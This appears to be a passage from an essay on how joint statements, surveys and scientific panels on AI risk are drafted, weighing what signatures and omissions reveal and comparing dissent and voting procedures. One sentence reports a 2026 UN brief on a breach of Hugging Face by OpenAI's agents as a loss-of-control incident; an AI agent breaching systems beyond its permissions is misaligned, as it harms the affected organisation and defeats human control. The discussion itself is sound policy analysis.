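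The Berlin deletions have no close parallel in the AI texts discussed so far. Governments do not approve the IDAIS statements or the Singapore reports line by line, and the chair decides the text of the International AI Safety Report. Signatories may still avoid a clause their government would dislike, but outsiders would be much less likely to notice, because an IDAIS statement has no underlying chapters to compare it with.

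AI researchers also have fewer models they all trust. In 2007, climate scientists could calculate most of the sea-level rise and disagreed about the rest. Participants in the AI workshop could not agree which type of model suits which risk, and many existing models cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. Jackson and colleagues warned that such models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A panel that added up the risks it could model and presented the total as its best estimate would repeat the mistake made with sea-level rise in 2007.

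An understated risk would be harder to detect in an AI assessment than in a climate assessment. Satellites can measure sea level every year, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can compare the forecasts with outcomes. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and remain in use.

The first five IPCC assessments came out five or six years apart, so an omission could go uncorrected for years. AI statements appear more often, and their drafters can correct omissions sooner. But a cutoff date for evidence would do more harm to an AI report than to a climate one, because a few months of research can change what experts think a model can do.

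Companies are also more closely involved in statements on AI risk than in climate assessments. Lobbyists from oil and coal firms could suggest wording when governments approved the first IPCC summaries, but during the second assessment a working group co-chair told observers to leave the floor to governments. AI developers' staff sign some of the joint statements and contribute to others, and their employers hold much of the evidence. Bommasani thought NeurIPS could manage these conflicts of interest as it does in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can easily find another reviewer for one paper but would struggle to assess the most advanced models without the people who build them. Commercial pressure may not always favour understatement, since a developer has reason to play down the danger of its product but also to persuade investors that the product is powerful.

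The biggest doubt about the comparison is whether AI scientists share the dislike of drama that Brysse and colleagues described. Hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, and organisers often invite people because those people are worried. The Singapore writers made several warnings starker in 2026 and dropped a passage about disagreement over loss of control, the opposite of what a bias towards least drama would produce. The bias seems more likely in long surveys of evidence, where contributors work much as IPCC authors do, than in open letters meant to sound an alarm.

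## What a reader can infer from a joint statement

Readers of a joint statement on AI risk see the finished text and a list of names. They seldom see drafts, so they have to infer from the wording how drafting shaped the text. Whether a claim in the text is true is a separate question from whether the signatories believe it. Both questions also apply to claims the text leaves out, but omissions are usually harder to interpret.

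### Twenty signatories and one claim

Suppose 20 scientists are drafting a statement, and any of them can have a claim removed. Each independently objects to a true claim with probability 0.05 and to a false claim with probability 0.20. All 20 then accept a true claim with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and a false claim with probability 0.80^20, or about 0.012. A true claim is therefore about 31 times as likely as a false one to reach the published text.

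A reader who finds the claim in the joint statement should multiply the odds that it is true by 31. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 97 per cent sure. The evidence is this strong, even though each person checking the claim lets through four false claims in five, because the claim has to get past all of them.

A claim's absence from the statement is much weaker evidence than its presence. The group removes a false claim about 99 per cent of the time, but it also removes a true one about 64 per cent of the time. Absence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.64 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.65, so a reader who started at 50 per cent would go down to 39 per cent.

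A claim's absence is an even worse guide to what the scientists think, because a large majority was willing to print the claims this group removed. On average, only 1.6 people out of 20 objected to a true claim that was removed, and about four objected to a false one.

The figure of 31 depends on the scientists deciding independently. If they all learned the subject from the same people and always reach the same verdict, 20 signatures provide no more evidence than one, and the factor drops to 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. The table adds less extreme cases, including ones in which people accept or remove the claim for reasons unrelated to its truth.

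| How the 20 scientists decide | Factor if the claim appears | Factor if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 31 | 0.65 |
| In four groups, each of which always agrees | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| All alike | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Independently, except for a 10% chance that loyalty makes them all accept the claim | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Independently, except for a 50% chance that an employer or government has the claim removed | 31 | 0.83 |
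| Independently 40% of the time, with the same 10% and 50% chances as above | 2.3 | 0.85 |

A one-in-ten chance that everyone approves the claim out of loyalty cuts the value of its presence as evidence from 31 to less than 4, because nearly all the false claims that survive will have got in that way. Outside pressure to remove the claim makes its absence less informative. If a group is exposed to both, the reader can infer little from the claim's presence or its absence.

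Shared training among the drafters makes a claim's presence in the statement less informative, but in this model it makes a claim's absence more informative, because a single eccentric can no longer remove a true claim. If the training has also given everybody the same wrong idea, the chance of an objection hardly depends on whether the claim is true, so both presence and absence are weak evidence.

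The probabilities are invented, and real ones would differ from clause to clause. Hardly anyone would object to "AI may cause serious harm" even if it were false, so its inclusion in a joint statement is weak evidence that it is true. Inclusion is much stronger evidence for a precise claim that people would have challenged if it were wrong.

A reader also rarely knows whether anybody proposed the missing claim. If there was only an even chance that someone did, the factor for its absence is again 0.83. Sometimes another document helps. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names no red lines, but many of its signatories seem to have had some in mind. They had already signed an earlier statement that listed several, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. These signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy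 of Artificial Intelligence.

Governments leave things out too. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times, published during the February 2025 summit, that the United States had insisted the summit's statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. If that report was right, the absence of existential risk from the text is good evidence of the US position but almost no evidence about the risk itself. An omission can also mean that the authors didn't know how to calculate something, as when the IPCC left fast-moving ice out of its sea-level range.

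### Accepting a claim without believing it

The 20 scientists in the example object to claims because they think they are false. Real signatories may not object to a claim they don't believe, and some philosophers think this is a normal part of how groups hold views.

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who studies collective belief, argued that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to it as a body, which roughly means they have agreed to let it stand as the group's position. On this account, a group's view is not simply what most of its members think. If two committees have the same members and one adopts a position after a discussion, it doesn't follow that the other holds that position too.

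Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, applied this account to scientific consensus. He argued that members need only accept a claim, which means taking it for granted when they reason together. Eighteenth-century scientists who described heat as a fluid called caloric all worked with the idea, though some thought the fluid was real and others treated it as a useful device.

The documents on AI contain a fairly close parallel to the two-committee example. Eight people endorsed the figure of one-third of research budgets in *Science* and then, in Venice, endorsed the vaguer "a significant fraction". Their opinions may have stayed the same even though the two groups they belonged to took different positions.

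A group can also accept a position to hide disagreement among its members. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006) studies scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and who had to weigh reaching a consensus against reporting accurately how far they disagreed. The US National Academy of Sciences published their report in 1956. According to Miller's summary, the leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed substantially about which doses were safe. They presented a united front partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and partly because they were convinced that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Since neither reason concerned which dose was right, a reader who counted each geneticist's endorsement as a separate check on the figure would have been misled.

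But leaving out a disagreement does not always mislead. Geneticists who differ about how much damage a dose does could still sincerely agree on a limit, just as judges with different theories of punishment can agree on a sentence. Reporting every dissenter can also mislead. Miller's example is the handful of scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS, even though the rest still have a consensus. A reader needs to know how many people disagreed and whether the advice would have changed if they had been right.

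Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, proposed a kind of agreement they call "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a position stand as the group's although a minority still disagrees. Such a group doesn't need to hide disagreement, and it has a reason to report accurately how far its members agree. In their account, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which they thought improves when there is a minority the others cannot dismiss. A signature then means that the signer thinks the group reached its position properly and is willing to let it stand.

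This account of signing is probably more realistic than one that requires belief in every line. Its weakness is that people can accept a position for practical reasons. Miller notes that a group may change its view without new evidence, because a different view would serve its goals better. Good deliberation should guard against that, but the Chatham House Rule and unpublished drafts make it almost impossible for a reader to tell whether the deliberation behind the IDAIS statements was good.

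Miller's own approach is to ask what best explains an agreement. People may agree because they know something. They may also have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch, or share a bias that none of them is likely to notice. Or they may have had reasons to agree whether or not the claim was true, as in the 1956 report. He argued that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

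- The members use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts.
- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim.
- The members are socially diverse.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and a joint text can meet them better for some claims than for others. The claim that people can get around AI safeguards meets them fairly well. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore report came from rival companies and many countries, and they could draw on attacks found in a large competition and on tampering experiments. A claim about when AI will outperform people meets them less well, because researchers disagree about which evidence counts and what the milestone is.

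Miller's conditions require a reader to judge whether different kinds of evidence really support the claim, but people defer to experts because they can't easily judge this themselves. Diversity can also be misleading. If a meeting's organisers invite people from six countries but choose only those already worried about AI, the participants' agreement about whether to worry is weaker evidence.

The number of people who agree also matters. According to a passage quoted by the blog Vridar (2025), a consensus among hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions is usually large enough to count. When only a handful of experts understand a subject, they may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell this from their agreement and have to follow the reasoning.

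### Why people signed the pause letter

Interviews with people who signed the 2023 pause letter show how much signatories' beliefs can differ from the text they sign. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The interviewees were on five continents and ranged from retired academics to company heads.

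Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

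They had other reasons for signing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to pay attention, and several others wanted the public to. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people who sign such a document obviously don't agree with everything in it, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

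Every interviewee who replied thought that AI developers were moving too fast, and none thought that the free market could be fully trusted with AI. A reader would have been right to infer serious concern from the signatures, but often wrong to infer that early signatories expected human extinction or thought a six-month pause was the right policy.

People who sign in this spirit do little to filter out false claims. Suppose each of 20 signatories objects to 1% of true clauses and 2% of false ones. If a clause survives all 20, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of only about 1.2. The pause letter's signatories did even less filtering, because they received a finished text. The factor of 31 therefore doesn't apply to an open letter, however many people sign it.

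The sample is a weak guide to signatories in general. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Respondents also answered after a month or more of public criticism of the letter, which may have affected how they remembered their reasons for signing. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". People who spend three days negotiating an IDAIS statement presumably disagree with fewer of its lines, but nobody seems to have published comparable interviews with them.

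### When experts expect AGI

Experts can answer a survey without needing anyone else to agree. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the relevant tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

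The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median forecasts put the chance of agreement at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The spread of these dates reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and doesn't measure disagreement among the experts.

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked readers in 2024 to take seriously the possibility of highly powerful AI "within the current decade or the next", which means by the end of 2039. Combining the panel's median answers suggests that a typical expert sees roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by then, although medians don't multiply exactly. Both that expert and someone who thought AGI was nearly certain by 2030 could honestly sign the sentence. It is therefore compatible with the survey but much less informative. It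 also sets a lower bar, since the AI that Bengio and colleagues described has to outperform people only across "many critical domains".

Experts' individual answers can differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question to the same panel about whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. A sentence that all of them could have signed would probably have said that AI "may" solve one by 2040, and readers would not have learned how confident the top quarter were.

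Older surveys gave an even wider range. In 2023 the median AI researcher expected a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2047, but individual answers ranged from a few years to hundreds of years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Wording matters in surveys as well as in joint statements. When the researchers were asked about the full automation of labour, their median answer moved by more than 69 years.

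### How large experts think the risk is

Most of the joint texts give no probability. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calls reducing extinction risk a priority but doesn't estimate the risk. The Red Lines signatories warned that control would become harder "in the coming years", and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence gives neither a date nor a probability.

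Surveys do give numbers, but these vary enormously with the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports another round of its panel's forecasts, from May and June 2026, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The 2023 figures below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares them with the opinions of an audience at Harvard.

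| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
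| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe by late 2030, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Saeri and colleagues' experts seem far more alarmed than the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose median for a catastrophe by 2030 was at most 1 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the word "catastrophe". For Saeri and colleagues it could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something such as democracy. The institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The statistics differ too, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a long way without moving the median, as in 2023. A reader of a joint warning about "catastrophe" could not tell which of these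 outcomes each signatory had in mind.

Signatories can also accept a warning while thinking the danger is exaggerated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

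Field also found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. People from both clusters can sign a sentence that expresses only concern. The most extreme views are even further apart. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero.

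These surveys do not show what the signatories of a particular text believed, because their respondents were different people, and results can depend heavily on who takes part. The audience at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, gave a median answer of about 50 per cent. Their question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5 per cent in 2023. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

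Organisers of joint texts often invite people who are already concerned. Surveys of researchers can be skewed as well. Only about 10 per cent of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme. If a joint text sounds more worried than a survey, its signatories may simply be more worried than the survey's respondents. A joint text that sounds calmer could still be weaker than what each of its signatories believes.

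A few people have contributed both to joint statements and to studies that collect experts' estimates. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore report, is also one of the many co-authors of Saeri and colleagues' study, most of whom took part as experts. But the study reports the experts' ratings anonymously and in aggregate, so a reader cannot compare one person's estimates with the text that person helped write.

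## Procedures that keep disagreement visible

Readers would have to infer much less if drafters published their disagreements, and several procedures allow this. Most of them make each participant less responsible for the final wording, so someone who dislikes a sentence doesn't have to block it.

### Leaving the last word to the chair

The chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, can keep a sentence that an adviser opposes. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedure for the first edition, which gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". Governments nominated an Expert Advisory Panel to comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus among its members, and Bengio would decide whatever they could not settle.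 Members would then see a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could ask for a dissent note in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member who loses an argument therefore has an option besides giving in or walking out. The rule also protects the report's content, because a firm objection adds a paragraph instead of removing a sentence, as it can under a signatory veto. But a great deal depends on the chair. Bengio has strong public views on the dangers of AI, and a chair with different views might have written a different report from the same advice.

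The procedure also rules out policy recommendations. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this idea to the United Nations committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, which assesses exposures and their effects but leaves safety standards to other bodies. They think this separation helped the committee keep governments' trust through periods of tension, but it also leaves the committee dependent on others to act on its findings. For AI, the ban removes the clauses that governments would probably fight over hardest, so a government can support the report without committing itself to any policy. But a minister deciding whether to license AI models will get only an account of the evidence, not a recommendation.

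### One dissenter out of 32

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a separate page for dissent, headed "Differing views". It was published in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. Both notes on the page are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. He was concerned that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The writers had acknowledged that nothing about AI's future was predetermined, but he thought their language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

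In his other note, Seoighe wanted later editions to assess how generative AI was affecting education, democratic processes and the wider information ecosystem, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He also called it a "significant omission" that the report did not discuss the role of human rights assessments before developers build and release a system.

An objection to tone is hard to resolve in a group that needs unanimity, because no single deletion can satisfy it. The report kept its tone, even though softening sentences throughout the text would have been easiest. Readers know that one member disliked the tone and why.

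The other 31 panel members recorded no dissent, but that doesn't mean they agreed. In the conclusion, the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Some members may have won the changes they wanted at the draft stage, and others may not have wanted their name and country printed beside a complaint. The 42 writers and senior advisers had no right to a dissent note. They included people who see the risks very differently, such as Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of warnings about extinction. The writers could only describe disagreement among experts in general, for example by stating that experts had reached no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were. Readers learn from this that experts disagree, but not how many are on each side.

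A dissent note may also reflect the views of people it doesn't name. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described his role on the next edition as a conduit for Irish expertise on AI. If he worked the same way in 2024, he may have used his two notes to pass on the views of several colleagues.

Bengio added his own note as chair, listing weaknesses that a group might have preferred to leave out. He wrote that the short timetable had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and that some important issues got little or no space. He wanted the next report to be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. He had kept company representatives out to avoid conflicts of interest, but now invited companies and civil society to send evidence.

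### What changed by 2026

The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the UK government (2025) says it used the same procedure. That procedure formally covered only the first report, but the summary in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still allows for dissent notes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026 with several changes.

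| Subject | Interim edition, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the content | The chair | The writing team "jointly", led by the chair |
| Disclaimer | The report "does not represent the views of the Chair", the contributors or governments | It "does not necessarily represent" them |
| AI companies | No company representatives | 18 companies among the reviewers |
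| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
| Differing views | A separate page with two notes | No such section in the table of contents |
| United States | A Commerce Department official on the panel | Not on the list of nominating countries |

The 2024 disclaimer is odd if read literally, because under it the report did not represent the views of Bengio, who had the final say on every sentence. The version that adds "necessarily" is more believable. It is less clear what the writing team's joint control means when writers disagree, but the chair still has ultimate responsibility, so he presumably decides.

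Review now has two stages. Specialists outside the writing team comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can correct mistakes about their own models but cannot veto a sentence. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", but they don't appear to have published the comments. If they published them with their responses, as the IPCC does for its chapters, readers could check whether a company had asked for a softer sentence and whether it got one.

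Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after consultation, partly to complement a new UN panel with a wider remit. A narrower report has fewer subjects to disagree about and more room for each. But people differ on which risks count as "emerging", and no dissent note records what others would have included. The narrower scope also went against Seoighe's request for more on society and human rights.

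The second edition also uses scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Scenarios can show disagreement without resolving it, though they aren't always informative. According to the executive summary, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Almost everyone can accept that sentence because it rules out almost nothing. A probability for each path would make it far more useful.

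The American refusal to back the second edition in 2026 shows why dissent notes are useful. It is unclear whether officials objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from international bodies, as the United States did that January from the World Health Organization. The chair's discretion did not include the power to make them explain. Readers know more about one Irish official's objections in 2024 than about why the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, withdrew its support.

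### Authors who need not agree

Authors can also use a disclaimer. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and 21 co-authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences. According to a note in the paper, each author contributed substantive ideas or work, which could mean writing, giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. Being listed as an author does not mean that a person endorses every claim, or that their employer endorses any of them.

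This let people inside AI companies work on a proposal to regulate those companies. An OpenAI employee who had doubts about licensing could improve the section on it instead of trying to get it cut. The 24 names are good evidence that the authors considered the paper worth their time, but they don't show how many authors wanted licences. The author list on the preprint of the *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and others is stronger evidence of agreement, because it came without such a note.

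Authors could recover much of the information lost in consensus drafting by publishing a grid that shows who supports each main recommendation. If 20 of the 24 authors supported registration and 11 supported licensing, lawmakers would know which proposal was safer to take up. Company staff might refuse to fill it in, because an employer would notice a mark beside "licensing" more easily than a name on a long paper. Publishing only the totals would give them some protection.

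### Two-thirds majorities

Groups can also vote. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, designed a voting system for a UN panel that governments were then negotiating. (Trager also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had 24 authors.) Working groups of specialists would approve their own reports by a two-thirds majority. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would combine these into an annual report. The committee would have to approve that report by consensus, but the norm would be to include "all credible positions", so a member who lost an argument could still see their view in the text.

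The report would then go to a council of 40 governments. Any of them could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. By contrast, a single government can hold up a sentence when the IPCC approves a summary line by line.

If each of 40 governments independently accepts a sentence with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them accept it is about 1 in 7,500. The chance that at least 27 accept it is about 98 per cent.

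Morse and colleagues chose this rule mainly for speed, because negotiations like those over climate reports would take too long for an annual report on AI. But governments that lose a vote may feel less bound by the result. The council would also have to approve the whole report by two-thirds, so 14 governments acting together could still stop it. If there is no penalty for adding footnotes, a government may add dozens, and readers could find it hard to tell a scientific objection from a diplomatic one.

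The plan also let two advisory bodies, one for industry and one for civil society, add footnotes, but only if all of a body's members agreed. This would repeat the problem of consensus drafting within the footnotes, limiting them to what every member accepted. If nine AI companies thought a passage exaggerated a danger and the tenth thought it was right, the industry body could not record any objection.

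### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting on one clause at a time can produce a text that contradicts itself. Suppose three scientists vote on whether current AI models give novices serious help with biological weapons, whether developers should delay any model that gives such help, and whether developers should therefore delay the current models.

| | Current models give serious help | Developers should delay any model that does | Developers should delay current models |
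|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Scientist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each scientist's position is consistent. Scientist 2 thinks the models are dangerous but would rather restrict who can use them than delay them. Scientist 3 would delay a dangerous model but doesn't think the current ones are dangerous. Yet the majority's text says that the models are dangerous, that developers should delay dangerous models, and that they should not delay these models.

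Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise under procedures other than simple majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit considered procedures that work for any consistent set of individual opinions, count everyone equally, and decide every clause by the same rule, using only the votes on that clause. They proved that no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for linked clauses like these.

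The group therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the first two clauses and accept whatever follows from them, but it would be recommending a delay that two of the three scientists oppose. It could instead vote only on the delay and publish its decision without reasons. Requiring unanimity would also avoid the contradiction, since each scientist's views are consistent, but these three would have nothing to publish. A chair with discretion over the whole text could fix the contradiction, but the fix would reflect the chair's opinion.

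A higher threshold can also help keep a statement consistent. If three clauses each pass with more than two-thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of voters reject each one. The rejections add up to less than the number of voters, so at least one person accepts all three clauses and they cannot contradict each other. Four linked clauses need a threshold above three-quarters, and long arguments need near-unanimity.

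The Oxford plan would not have provided this protection, because governments would vote on changes to the experts' text, and any sentence they didn't change would stay. Suppose the experts write all three clauses, as Scientist 1 would, and 13 of the 40 governments agree with Scientist 1, 13 with Scientist 2 and 14 with Scientist 3. An amendment against the delay passes with 27 votes, but attempts to remove the other two clauses fail with 14 and 13 votes, so the report contradicts itself. Somebody would probably notice before the council approved the whole text, but fixing the contradiction would mean reopening a vote that one side had just won.

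### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

Governments did not adopt the council or its voting rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

The resolution that founded the UN's AI panel doesn't explain how the panel should settle disagreements. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the panel to write its own rules. The Assembly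 was able to pass the resolution by consensus because the drafters had left out what divided them.

In February 2026, governments in the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews reported. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite the US vote. Members do not represent their countries, so a government can oppose the panel without removing its country's scientists' views from the discussion. American officials also attended the Geneva meeting where the panel presented its work in July, though only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

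The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, with a fuller report due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Preliminary Report's disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably should be "unanimous". The disclaimer doesn't state how many members supported each finding, so a finding might have had the support of 39 members or of 25.

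A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had played down its disagreements, even though its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority positions, and summaries of its meetings. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect hostility towards it.

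Their complaint about procedure is convincing. They also complain that the report emphasizes catastrophic risk and covers existing inequalities less thoroughly, but this is more debatable. Six of the eight headings in its main chapter on the evidence concern matters such as unequal access, the concentration of AI in a few hands, and human rights. However, headings don't show how much weight the members gave each subject, and without a record of how they chose the subjects, neither side can settle the point.

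The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy either, but a text without recommendations can still favor one course of action. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society vulnerable. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, describes a similar dilemma in its executive summary but mentions only the danger of being too late. Neither group makes recommendations, but a reader of the UN version is more likely to conclude that governments should hurry.

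The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, though Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny. The first, released on 21 September 2026, was about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. They neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. This approach is sensible when members disagree about the future, since they can all accept the same account of what has happened.

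### Printing the numbers

Tucker and colleagues also wanted the panel to use calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty. Drafters could go further and publish each person's probability estimate, so that no one has to agree on a single word for how likely something is.

The seven scientists in the earlier example, who put the risk of a catastrophe at 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 per cent, could jointly claim only that it is at least 2 per cent. If they publish their separate estimates instead, readers can see that the median is 6 per cent and that the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. No scientist has a veto, because each estimate can be published without the others' agreement.

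The group still has to agree on a question, but people who disagree about the answer can often do that. The London signatories wrote that significant damage was "likely" in the coming year. The organisers could instead have asked each signatory to estimate the chance that non-state actors using AI would cause at least $1 billion of damage by the end of April 2027. Some might have pushed for a threshold of $10 billion, knowing that it would produce a lower and less alarming figure. Asking about both amounts would remove most of the incentive to argue over which to use.

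Participants might also exaggerate. If the scientist at 9 per cent claims 90 instead, the group's average rises from 5.7 to 17.3 per cent, but the median stays at 6. Publishing the median and the full spread therefore makes exaggeration less rewarding. Organisers could collect the answers privately before the meeting and again at the end to see whether discussion had changed anyone's mind. Once the forecast date passed, readers could check the answers, which they can't do with a word like "likely".

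Numbers have disadvantages as well. A figure from seven people can look more scientific than it is, particularly when they have little evidence to base it on because the event has never happened. A company employee may be willing to sign a warning but not to have a probability of disaster published under their name, so the answers would probably need to be anonymous. A median also can't settle what governments should do, so the closest equivalent for recommendations is to print how many participants supported each one.

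### An AI system as mediator

A machine could do some of the work of finding acceptable wording. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024, reports the best-known test. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google DeepMind, built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it on small groups of British participants who discussed political questions.

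Each participant first wrote an opinion. A language model used the opinions to draft several group statements, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. Participants criticised the winning statement in writing, the system revised it, and the participants judged the new versions.

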